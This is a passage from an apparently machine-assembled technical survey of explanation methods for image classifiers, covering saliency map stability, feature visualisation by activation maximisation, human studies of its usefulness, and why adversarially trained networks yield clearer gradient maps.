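The constructed examples show how far maps can differ, but not how much they differ between networks trained in practice. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares how models' maps rank regions of a picture. The main correlations between these rankings stayed highly stable for ResNet50 and InceptionV3 across training runs with different random starting weights. Individual maps can vary between runs, so this is evidence of stability in regional patterns across many pictures, not in single pixels.

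*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), a position paper on medical images, describes maps that emphasise different regions after fine-tuning even though classification performance stays the same. It argues that any claim that explanations are stable must name the method that produced them, because the claim may not hold for other methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

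Equal accuracy is a much weaker condition than identical behaviour on every natural image. Two networks can both be right 95% of the time while one recognises boats by their hulls and the other by the water, and their maps should then differ. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that any explanation, even a perfectly faithful one, describes only one of many equally accurate models. The paper proposes fixing the set of concepts and the way of assigning credit during training. That may make explanations easier to compare, but the models themselves can still differ. By contrast, $f$ and $g$ classify every natural image identically, so a difference between their maps cannot reflect a difference in how they classify those images.

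Choosing a method with better formal properties may not remove the dependence on the gradient. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) considers methods that satisfy three common requirements: the credits add up to the change in output, a feature that matters gets credit, and the credits for a sum of models equal the sum of each model's credits. It proves that any such method equals gradient times input plus a remainder, and that the method is similar to gradient times input when the model is sufficiently smooth. Deep ReLU networks bend sharply, so the remainder could be large. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements together, and conclude that a map has meaning only relative to its assumptions.

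Recent work on making maps more stable mostly supports the account based on curvature. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) links the stability of maps in convolutional networks to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Larger learning rates favour flatter solutions with more stable maps. In vision transformers with the usual softmax attention, stability depends instead on how widely the network spreads its attention over the image patches.

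*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that training on adversarial examples concentrated saliency maps on fewer pixels and made them more stable when the input was noisy, but could make them less stable relative to the network's output. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps during training recovered much of this lost stability.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) offers guarantees for individual pixels, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the overall similarity between two maps. These guarantees limit how much a small change to the image can alter the map, but they do not show that the marked pixels matter to the classification. For example, a map that always marked the centre of the picture would be perfectly stable but contain no information about the network.

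## Synthetic images of what a neuron prefers, tested against photographs

A saliency map describes a network's response to one photograph. To find out what a single neuron responds to in general, researchers use activation maximisation, which generates an image that activates the neuron as strongly as possible. The same kind of search produces class images and fooling images when applied to a network's output. A neuron inside the network has no label for what it should respond to, so researchers have to check the synthetic image against the neuron's responses to photographs.

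### Maximising a neuron or a channel

The search uses gradient ascent on the neuron's activation $f(x)$ for an image $x$. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the usual update,

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The search usually starts from random noise and finds only a local maximum, so the result depends on the starting point and on the path.

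The most widely used version of the method comes from *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which applied it to GoogLeNet, also known as Inception-V1. The search can target one neuron (a filter at one position in a convolutional layer) or a whole channel (the filter's responses at all positions). If a filter's responses at four positions are 0, 3, 1 and 0, maximising the second neuron means increasing the 3, while maximising the channel means increasing the total of 4. This total grows fastest if the preferred pattern appears in many places, so channel images tend to be full of repetitions.

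Without further constraints, the search produces noise and meaningless high-frequency patterns that activate the neuron strongly. After many steps, some of what the neuron detects in photographs also appears, but the noise dominates. Olah and colleagues do not fully understand why, but they suspect that the cause is the checkerboard patterns that strides and pooling create in gradients. The search repeatedly adds the gradient to the image, so any pattern present in every gradient builds up. For example, the strided filter described earlier has the gradient [1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1] for every input. Starting from a row of zeros, ten steps of size 0.1 reproduce this pattern exactly in the image. Adversarial examples are probably related, since they also consist of many small changes that add up.

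### Penalties, transformations and learned priors

One remedy is to penalise high frequencies, for example with a total-variation penalty like the one Fong and Vedaldi used on their masks. If the penalty sums the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, the row [0, 1, 0, 1] has a penalty of 3, while a gradual rise from 0 to 1 in three equal steps has a penalty of only 0.33. But a single sharp edge, [0, 0, 1, 1], has a penalty of 1, so this method also discourages edges, which the neuron may detect. Blurring the image after each optimisation step has the same drawback. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges, reduces the problem slightly.

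Random transformations make the image less dependent on exact pixel positions. Before each step, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel turns into its opposite when it moves by one pixel, so it can't reliably activate the neuron. A patch of fur still looks like fur after these changes. Fong and Vedaldi's random shifts suppress artifacts in masks for the same reason.

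The strongest constraint is a learned prior, a model of what photographs look like. It can be a generator, a network trained to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. The search then adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels, so it can only reach pictures the generator can produce.

Olah and colleagues also changed the steps of the search by describing the image as a sum of waves, rescaled so that all frequencies carry equal energy, and removing the correlations between colours. This reduces high frequencies in each step without changing which images are maxima. It can still change which local maximum the search reaches, and they could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also acts as a constraint.

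### What comes from the network and what from the constraint

Olah and colleagues arrange these choices on a spectrum. At one end, an image optimized without constraints reflects only the network, but it resembles an adversarial example. At the other end are the photographs in a dataset that activate the neuron most. These are natural, but they include everything that occurs together with the neuron's preferred feature. For example, the photographs that most activate a neuron that responds to dogs' eyes will mostly show whole dogs.

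Learned priors have a similar problem. Suppose a neuron responds to orange fur and the generator has only learned to draw whole animals. The result may be a convincing fox whose ears and snout have no effect on the neuron. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that learned priors give the most photorealistic images but can make it unclear which parts of an image come from the network. A smoothness penalty causes the same uncertainty on a smaller scale, as it did with Fong and Vedaldi's masks.

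Their main argument for synthetic images is that optimisation can separate what causes a neuron to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. Photographs rarely show a dog's eyes without the rest of the dog, but optimisation can produce the eyes alone, because the objective doesn't reward adding ears if they don't raise the activation.

One of their examples both supports this argument and complicates it. A neuron's synthetic image looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. They then generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, but they shared the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the neuron also pointed to texture, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture, so the first image had suggested too narrow an interpretation. However, rewarding differences can introduce unrelated details, including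 eyes. Some neurons also have no single preferred feature, such as one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

### Can people predict the response to a photograph?

If a synthetic image shows what a neuron or channel detects, a person who has seen it should be able to predict the response to new photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with channels of Inception-V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images that activated a channel very strongly or very weakly. The references were either synthetic images, made with Olah and colleagues' method, or ImageNet photographs. Participants then saw two new photographs, one with a very high activation and one with a very low activation, and tried to pick the one with the high activation.

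In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Without references, they performed close to chance (50%). When they answered correctly, they were also more confident with photographs and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. A second experiment, with 23 participants, compared ways of presenting the references. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating references, accuracy was 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. With a single strongly activating reference, accuracy was 64% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Experts in convolutional networks did no better than other participants, and channels hand-picked for their clear synthetic images were not significantly easier than random ones.

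Synthetic images clearly contain some information about responses to photographs, but less than a simple set of example photographs. Borowski and colleagues defend testing on photographs, though it may seem unfair to the synthetic images, because an explanation is meant to show how the network responds to natural images. Fong and Vedaldi proposed the same standard. The accuracies are probably close to the best people could achieve with these references, because the two test photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's responses. Telling a moderate activation from a weak one should be harder.

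*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) raises another objection to such tests. With only two options, a person can sometimes find the right one by ruling out the other, without knowing what the channel detects. How often this works depends on the network, so the effective chance level can differ between models. This matters most for comparisons between models, such as a later study of nine vision models which found that more capable ones were not necessarily easier to interpret. It matters less for Borowski and colleagues' comparison of two kinds of reference on the same network, since elimination should help in both conditions.

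### Covering part of the photograph

The prediction task does not directly test the argument about causes, because a person can choose the right photograph of a dog without knowing whether the channel responds to the eyes or the fur. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes an experiment in which people predicted the effect of an intervention. The researchers made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered a square of 90 × 90 pixels in each with a uniform colour. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy, and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

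Fifty people recruited online took part in each of five conditions. Four groups saw nine reference images for the channel, and one group saw none.

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Other references (photographs, a mixture, or photographs blurred outside the key patch) | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Synthetic images helped, but no more than photographs did. The two first authors also took the test and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the online participants. Simple rules that don't use any information about the channel performed nearly as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was correct 63% of the time, and so was choosing the copy whose hidden area varied less in colour and brightness.

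These results are evidence against a large practical advantage from separating causes, though the task may have been too hard to reveal a smaller one. The blurred photographs left only the most important patch sharp, which should have made the answer much easier to find, but they did not raise accuracy either. A fixed square may also cover several features, or only part of the relevant one. Participants tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation, and accuracy varied greatly between channels. Zimmermann and colleagues found no evidence for a special causal benefit, which leaves open whether synthetic images help with particular neurons, such as the one that responded to fur.

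### Comparing activations layer by layer

People might fail to use information that a synthetic image does contain. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, avoided this problem by comparing the network's internal responses. They argued that if a synthetic image of a cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same neurons in the layers before the output as a photograph of a cat. They used class units in the last layer of Inception-V1 because we know what each one should respond to.

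For each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations produced by two images. They did this for pairs of photographs of the same class ($r_{\text{same}}$), pairs from different classes ($r_{\text{diff}}$), and pairs of a photograph and a synthetic image for the same class ($r_{\text{syn}}$). They then rescaled the results:

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{syn}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

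A value of 1 means the synthetic image is as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs are to each other. A value of 0 means it is only as similar to them as photographs from other classes are. For example, correlations of 0.4 within a class, 0.2 between classes and 0.25 between the synthetic image and photographs of its class would give a value of 0.25.

Because the network has 138 layers and sublayers, Geirhos and colleagues limited the comparison to ten random classes with ten synthetic images each. Over roughly the first two-thirds of the network, the similarity value was close to 0, meaning that a synthetic cat was no more similar to a photographed cat than a photographed pizza was. Similarity rose in the last third, as expected near the unit that the search had maximised. The researchers would accept differences in simple features such as colours, but they expected more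 similarity in layers that respond to parts of objects. They conclude that these synthetic images do not explain how the network processes natural images.

They also tested whether the images fail simply because they are unfamiliar, using photographs from NINCO, a dataset of objects outside ImageNet's classes. In most layers, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object were much more similar than a synthetic image and an ImageNet photograph of the same class. Ordinary unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the result, although synthetic images may be further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

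The measure may still underestimate what a synthetic image has in common with photographs. It compares activations position by position, up to 802,816 of them in one layer, so a synthetic image with cat faces scattered across it could get a low value because of its layout, even if it activates the right filters. Photographs of a class also share backgrounds. If a unit responds only to cows, a synthetic image that leaves out the grass will be less similar to cow photographs, though Olah and colleagues consider leaving it out an advantage. Geirhos and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a unit responds only to grass and a realistic picture of cows on grass passes the check. But neither layout nor background fully explains values near 0, since an image that isolates the cow should still share the cow's features with the photographs. The result covers one network and one method of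 generating images.

### What the strongest image leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what a user can infer about a neuron from the images that activate it most and least. Their theorems treat a neuron as a function $f$ from images with pixel values between 0 and 1 to activations between 0 and 1. The user knows the two images and their activations exactly, and applies a fixed rule to predict $f(x)$ for every other image. The rule's error is its largest mistake on any possible image.

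Two functions of two pixels show the problem:

$$f_1 = a, \qquad f_2 = 1 - b$$

Both functions have a maximum of 1 at the picture (1, 0) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 1), but at (1, 1), $f_1$ is 1 and $f_2$ is 0. A user who has only the two pictures and their activations can't tell which function produced them, so any prediction for (1, 1) will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the functions. Always guessing 0.5, without looking at the pictures, is never wrong by more than 0.5.

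The main theorem extends this to neural networks, piecewise linear functions and functions that only rise or only fall. For every such function and every prediction rule, another function of the same type has the same two images, and the rule is wrong about at least one of the two functions by half the range of activations or more. In general, the user can't even reliably tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Stronger assumptions, such as that the activation changes only slowly between similar images, can make it possible to predict which is closer. An L2 penalty can help with linear functions, because the maximizing image then reflects the weights, as in the class image for the two-pixel classifier.

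The theorem is a worst-case result that counts mistakes on every possible image, including static. It does not establish how often training produces neurons that mislead people. It is compatible with the 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues measured, since people's guesses may be accurate for the neurons that training tends to produce. But it rules out a guarantee based on the synthetic images alone. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can change a unit's synthetic image while barely changing the unit's behaviour on photographs.

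If simple functions are easier to infer from their maxima, people should find neurons that behave more linearly easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with data from an earlier human study of 84 units. They started the search from strongly activating photographs and measured how much the gradient turned between steps. Units whose gradient turned less early in the search were easier to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36. A second measure, how far the whole path deviated from a straight line, showed no such relationship, so they call the evidence preliminary. They advise using synthetic images to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and looking at photographs as well.

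### Recent methods

The constraints from 2017 are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) combines total variation, an L2 penalty and random transformations to generate images of features found by a sparse autoencoder. This kind of network breaks a layer's activations into a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Visualizing these features instead of single neurons may help when a neuron responds to both cats and cars, but each image still shows only what activates the feature most.

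*Probing the Probes* (2025) generates images for directions in a layer's activations that stand for concepts such as "boat" or "horse". Optimising the images without random transformations produced high-frequency artifacts, while adding the transformations produced exaggerated features of the concept that matched those in representative photographs. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) varied the optimisation settings on ResNet50, VGG16 and Inception-V3, and found that the images for output classes stayed broadly stable and easy to interpret. This is useful evidence that the images don't depend on one lucky setting. However, people can more easily find a class in an image when they already know what it is, and stability across settings doesn't show that photographs activate the same features.

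Newer methods try to keep the images closer to photographs. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO), a 2023 method that fixes the strength of every wave in the image and changes only the phases, which determine where the waves line up to form edges and shapes. This prevents high frequencies from dominating, but it does not guarantee a natural image, because an image with natural wave strengths and random phases looks like cloudy noise. The paper therefore overstates the effect when it says that the constraint keeps the image within the distribution of natural images.

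*VITAL* (2025) instead adjusts the synthetic image until its features inside the network are distributed similarly to those of real images. It sorts both sets of values and matches them in order, from smallest to largest. According to the paper, CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text, recognised these images better than those from earlier methods, and participants in two user studies found them easier to interpret. If people or CLIP recognise an image, that shows it looks like its class, but not that the neuron uses what they recognise. Geirhos and colleagues' comparison would test this more directly, although VITAL might do well on it partly because it already matches internal features.

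Diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, provide much stronger priors. *DEXTER* (2025) optimises a text prompt so that the picture Stable Diffusion generates from it activates the chosen neurons. The pictures are realistic, but the prompt has to put the neuron's preference into words, which may be impossible for a texture that has no name. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also objects that putting preferences into words loses information, especially for units inside the network, and adds that hand-made constraints can introduce biases. It proposes a diffusion-based method, EnergyDPS, to avoid the loss of information.

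*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies activation maximisation to features inside diffusion models. The search starts from a picture that the model generated with the feature already strengthened. This helps keep the result natural, but some of its content may be left over from the starting picture.

Some of the best support for synthetic images comes from brain experiments. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) trained a model to predict brain activity, measured by fMRI, from a network's activations, then generated images to maximise the predicted response of particular visual regions. When people viewed these images in the scanner, the targeted regions responded reliably. A pattern that only exploits a quirk of one network would be unlikely to do this, so the images probably contain features that matter outside the network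 too. Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, generate preferred images for both brain regions and network units by combining a variational autoencoder with a diffusion model, which avoids a separate search for each image. They report stronger control of the responses and more realistic images than a recent competing method. But a strong response to a generated image doesn't show which of its features drive the response to an ordinary photograph.

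## Why adversarially trained networks give clearer saliency maps

A network may classify photographs partly by patterns that people can't recognise. Smoothing a saliency map, filtering it or projecting it onto the image manifold removes such patterns, on the assumption that they have little to do with the classification. If the network does use them, the cleaned map leaves out evidence that the noisy map showed accurately.

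### Ten thousand weak clues

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple dataset in which this happens. Each example belongs to one of two classes, $y = 1$ or $y = -1$. One input equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other $d$ inputs is almost pure noise, with a mean of $\eta y$ and a standard deviation of 1. If $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.04$, the sign of a single noisy input matches the class just 51.6% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is four standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the class about 99.997% of the time.

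A classifier that uses only the average of the weak inputs has the same tiny derivative for each of them and a derivative of zero for the clear input. Its saliency map is uniformly grey except at the clear input, which is the one a person would look at. If the weak inputs differed in strength, the map would look like random noise, but it would still correctly show what the classifier uses.

The same classifier is easy to fool. For an example with $y = 1$, lowering every weak input by 0.08 moves their average from 0.04 to −0.04, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the clear clue withstands any change smaller than 1, but it is right only 95% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable on their dataset. Any classifier that is at least 99% accurate on ordinary examples is at most 19% accurate under attack.

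### Training against the worst small change

Adversarial training makes a network resist such attacks. It looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the training error $J$ low even after the most harmful small change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} J(x+\delta, y; \theta)\right]$$

For each batch of photographs, a gradient search first alters the images to raise the network's error as far as it can within the limit $\epsilon$. The training procedure then updates the weights to reduce the error on the altered photographs, which keep their correct labels. For one set of CIFAR-10 networks, Tsipras and colleagues allowed each colour value to change by up to 4/255. Training takes longer this way because every weight update needs a new search.

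Tsipras and colleagues mapped the gradient of the training error for ordinary photographs and digits, with no processing except rescaling the values and clipping the extremes. The maps of ordinarily trained networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features of the object. They also changed the images by following the gradient much further than they had during training. This produced a noisy copy of the original picture when they used an ordinary network, but the picture often came to resemble another class when they used an adversarially trained one.

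Tsipras and colleagues judged the maps by eye and call these experiments exploratory. They suggest that people also ignore small pixel changes, so a network that has learned to ignore them should be closer to human vision. That explains why the noise fades but not why the remaining sensitivity follows the object.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses a robust classifier's gradients to steer an image generator. Srinivas and Fleuret had shown that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients without affecting its accuracy, and the paper argues that a robust classifier's gradients are harder to alter this way because the attacks used in training depend on them. The argument works for the gradient of the training error, which the paper uses, but not for the gradient of a single class score. If we add the same function to every class score, it cancels in the softmax for both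 attacked and ordinary pictures, so adversarial training does not constrain it directly. Robust networks' class-score maps do look clear in practice, but the training objective does not guarantee this.

### Learning from wrong labels

The dataset with 10,000 weak clues is artificial. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether real photographs also contain useful patterns that people can't see. They treat a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful but non-robust if it normally agrees with the class but small changes can reverse this:

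$$\mathbb{E}\left[y f(x)\right] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\right] < 0$$

In the artificial dataset, the first quantity is 0.04 for each weak input, and the second is −0.04 when the attack can change the input by 0.08.

Ilyas and colleagues started with an ordinarily trained network. For each training photograph, they picked a new class, altered the photograph slightly until the network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. A photograph of a dog might still look like a dog but be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network on the altered photographs with their new labels and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

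They picked the new classes either at random or by a fixed rule, such as always changing dog to cat. The table gives accuracy on unaltered photographs for CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animal classes into broad ones such as dog, bird and insect.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
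| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When the new labels are random, the visible shape of a dog carries almost no information about the label. Under the fixed rule, the shape is misleading, because a network that learned to recognise dogs by it would call every real dog a cat. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned from the small alterations. Since what it learned also works on unaltered photographs, the patterns it learned for each class must also occur in unaltered photographs of that class.

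In the random version, altering an image towards "cat" might add a faint trace of a cat's visible features, which the new network could learn from. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh, who found that such traces could account for a small amount of the accuracy. The fixed rule largely avoids this problem, because under it the visible features point strongly to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues also cite Preetum Nakkiran, who made adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. So only some adversarial changes exploit patterns that predict the class in real photographs, and a noisy gradient may contain both kinds of change.

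These results challenge Fong and Vedaldi's view that artifacts belong to images outside a network's normal operation. If an invisible pattern occurs in ordinary photographs and predicts their class, a network that responds to it is using evidence of the class. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that methods that make maps look cleaner can hide features the network relies on, and that no map of a network that relies on invisible patterns can be both faithful and meaningful to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, suggests that people may miss these patterns because our eyesight is not sharp enough or because the patterns are fine details spread across the whole picture. A filter such as FORGrad deletes this kind of detail.

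The experiment does not show how much an ordinary network relies on these patterns when it can also use the object's shape, or which specks in a particular saliency map belong to the patterns. It also gives no reason to think that the swirls on Fong and Vedaldi's cup occur in photographs of any object.

### Why robustness changes the gradient

Ilyas and colleagues also made the opposite kind of dataset, which kept mainly the features that a robust network uses. For each training photograph, they took an unrelated photograph and adjusted it until it produced the same response in the robust network's second-to-last layer as the training photograph did. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was fairly accurate on both unmodified and adversarial photographs. When they used a standard network to make the pictures instead, the new network was accurate on unmodified photographs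 but had almost no robustness. This suggests that a network's vulnerability comes at least partly from patterns in its training data.

They work out the effect on the gradient exactly for two classes with normally distributed inputs. Suppose that pixel $a$ averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, while pixel $b$ averages 0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference in $b$ is harder to see but more reliable. The best classifier weights each pixel by its average divided by its variance, which gives (1, 20). Its map shows almost nothing but $b$, and rightly so, because the classifier is 98.7% accurate and $a$ alone would give only 84%. Adversarial training has the effect of replacing each variance $v$ with

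$$v_r = \frac{v}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{v}{\lambda} + \frac{v^2}{4}}$$

where $\lambda$ gets smaller as the permitted change gets larger. With $\lambda = 10$, the weights become about (0.84, 1.46), so $b$ has less than twice the weight of $a$ instead of 20 times. The angle between the gradient and the line that joins the two class averages falls from 76° to 49°, which makes a step along the gradient look more like a change from one class to the other. Accuracy falls to 91%. The map is clearer because the classifier makes less use of its most reliable evidence.

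### Noise along and away from the manifold

Srinivas and colleagues explain the clearer maps differently. In their account, robust training mainly removes sensitivity to changes that lead away from natural images. They define two quantities for a class output $f$ at an image $x$:

$$\rho_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\right]}, \qquad \rho_2 = \frac{\lVert \nabla f - \nabla_{\text{on}} f\rVert^2}{\lVert \nabla f\rVert^2}$$

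Here $u$ is random noise, $u_{\text{off}}$ is its part at right angles to the image manifold, and $\nabla_{\text{on}} f$ is the part of the gradient along the manifold. A low $\rho_1$ means little of the network's response to noise comes from the off-manifold part, a property they call off-manifold robustness. A low $\rho_2$ means the gradient lies mostly along the manifold, which they call on-manifold gradient alignment. They prove the two quantities are equal in the limit of very small Gaussian noise.

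Suppose the gradient is (3, 4) and the manifold runs along the first axis. Noise $(u_1, u_2)$ changes the output by about $3u_1 + 4u_2$. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared change is $9\sigma^2 + 16\sigma^2 = 25\sigma^2$. The off-manifold part contributes $16\sigma^2$, so $\rho_1 = 16/25 = 0.64$. Removing the on-manifold part (3, 0) from the gradient leaves (0, 4), so $\rho_2$ is also $16/25$. With stronger noise, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ can differ because the output may no longer be close to linear and the manifold may curve.

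The theorem does not explain why robust training should produce a low value, so Srinivas and colleagues consider a network whose training penalises the squared length of the gradient. In the example, the penalty is proportional to $9 + 16$. Reducing the 4 to zero removes most of the penalty without changing the score of any natural image, much as a penalty on large weights would reduce the unused weight in the two-function example. Reducing the 3 also lowers the penalty but weakens a response that the network may need to classify photographs, so off-manifold sensitivity should disappear first.

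They acknowledge that this is not a rigorous proof and that their case rests on experiments. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) relies on their account when it chooses robust networks, and describes the gradients of such networks as "forced" to lie approximately along the manifold. This is true only of networks that are already off-manifold robust.

### Signal and distractor

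A gradient along the manifold can still highlight the wrong part of a picture. If a dataset shows cats and dogs in front of all kinds of backgrounds, replacing a lawn with a carpet gives another natural image but doesn't change the label. Srinivas and colleagues divide a picture into the signal, which carries information about the label, and the distractor, which is independent of it. They prove that the gradient of the best possible classifier lies only along the signal part of the manifold, so it is zero on the distractor. They hypothesize that saliency maps look sensible to people exactly when the model's gradient has this property.

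Which parts of an image belong to the signal depends on the data. If most boats in a dataset are on water, the water is informative about the label, so it is part of the signal, and even a perfect classifier's map may highlight it. With many varied classes, almost every part of an image may be informative. Srinivas and colleagues accept that a correct map would then highlight nearly everything and be of little use as an explanation.

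One test of the distractor idea used MNIST digits with an added letter "A" unrelated to the label. A standard ResNet-18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

### Three degrees of robustness

In their main experiments, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training, each at many strengths. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder and measured how much each classifier's output changed when they added noise of a fixed size along the manifold or at right angles to it. They measured how sensible a map looked by comparing it with the gradient of a diffusion model, which points towards more probable images. For this comparison they used LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity based on AlexNet's internal responses.

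They distinguish three regimes:

- **Weak robustness:** the network is accurate but still more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise, and its maps look noisy.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness:** off-manifold sensitivity has dropped below on-manifold sensitivity, which has hardly changed. The network is still accurate, and its maps are most similar to the diffusion model's gradients.
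- **Excessive robustness:** the network also stops responding to changes along the manifold. Accuracy drops steeply, and the maps become less similar to the diffusion model's gradients again.

The pattern was similar across the kinds of robust training tested on CIFAR-10. On a 64 × 64 pixel version of ImageNet, similarity also peaked at an intermediate strength. These results are good evidence that more robustness does not always make a map clearer, but weaker evidence that the gradients lie along the manifold. Noise of a fixed size spreads over all the directions available to it, and far more directions lie off the manifold than along it. If the manifold had 100 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, equal responses to the two kinds of noise would mean that the off-manifold part of the gradient still had about 30 times the squared length of the on-manifold part. In that case $\rho_2$ would be 0.97,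 even though the network had reached the border of the middle regime.

The results are also relevant to the disagreement with Ilyas and colleagues. In these experiments, much of the off-manifold sensitivity disappeared while the networks were still accurate, so part of a standard network's gradient probably makes little difference to its accuracy. If robust training removed only useful but invisible evidence, accuracy should have fallen from the start. But an autoencoder that compresses pictures to a few numbers is likely to lose faint, fine patterns. If some of those patterns predict the class, the experiment would wrongly count a network's sensitivity to them as off-manifold.

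### Evidence that belongs to other pictures

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested whether the pixels with the largest derivatives carry the most information about the class. Their measure, DiffROAR, extends the retraining benchmark of Hooker and colleagues. They trained one network on images that keep only the highest-ranked pixels and another on images that keep only the same number of lowest-ranked pixels, then subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A random ranking scores zero on average.

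For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on ten broad classes of ImageNet photographs, the DiffROAR score was negative whenever the pictures kept less than 40% of their pixels, meaning that the pixels with the smallest derivatives predicted the class better than those with the largest. For adversarially trained ResNets the score was positive, and it grew with the size of the changes used in training. Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by absolute derivative, which avoids the problem with signs in Hooker and colleagues' test. However, DiffROAR shares ROAR's drawback of scoring a newly trained network rather than the original.

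Shah and colleagues built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which part of each picture determines the label. Each picture has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains the same kind of square patch in every picture. The digit is at the top in half of the pictures and at the bottom in the rest. Standard and robust networks were both 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the patch changed almost none of their answers. Yet the standard networks' maps highlighted both the patch and the digit, while the robust networks' maps highlighted only the digit.

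When Shah and colleagues put the digit at the top of every picture, the standard networks' maps also stopped highlighting the patch. They conclude that a standard network's gradient highlights places where evidence appears in other pictures, an effect they call feature leakage.

A smaller example shows how it can arise. Suppose that a picture has ten inputs and that one of the first five is 1 or −1, depending on the class, while all the others are zero. The classifier

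$$f = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

is always right. If the evidence is in $x_3$, the gradient is still 1 for all of the first five inputs and 0 for the rest. A linear classifier can do no better, because its gradient is the same for every picture. Shah and colleagues prove that leakage can also occur in a very wide network with one hidden layer, which could in principle single out $x_3$. For a dataset like this one, they show that there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient is equally large at all the relevant positions. In an experiment with 10,000 hidden neurons, ordinary training gave the same result, while adversarial training with changes of up to 0.35 gave maps that clearly highlighted the one informative input.

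They leave open how adversarial training does this, but the example suggests one way. If an attacker can change every input by 0.35, the sum can fall from 1 to $1 - 5 \times 0.35 = -0.75$, and the classifier is wrong. A classifier can prevent this by ignoring small values:

$$f_r = \sum_{j=1}^{5} \left[\max(0, x_j - 0.5) - \max(0, -x_j - 0.5)\right]$$

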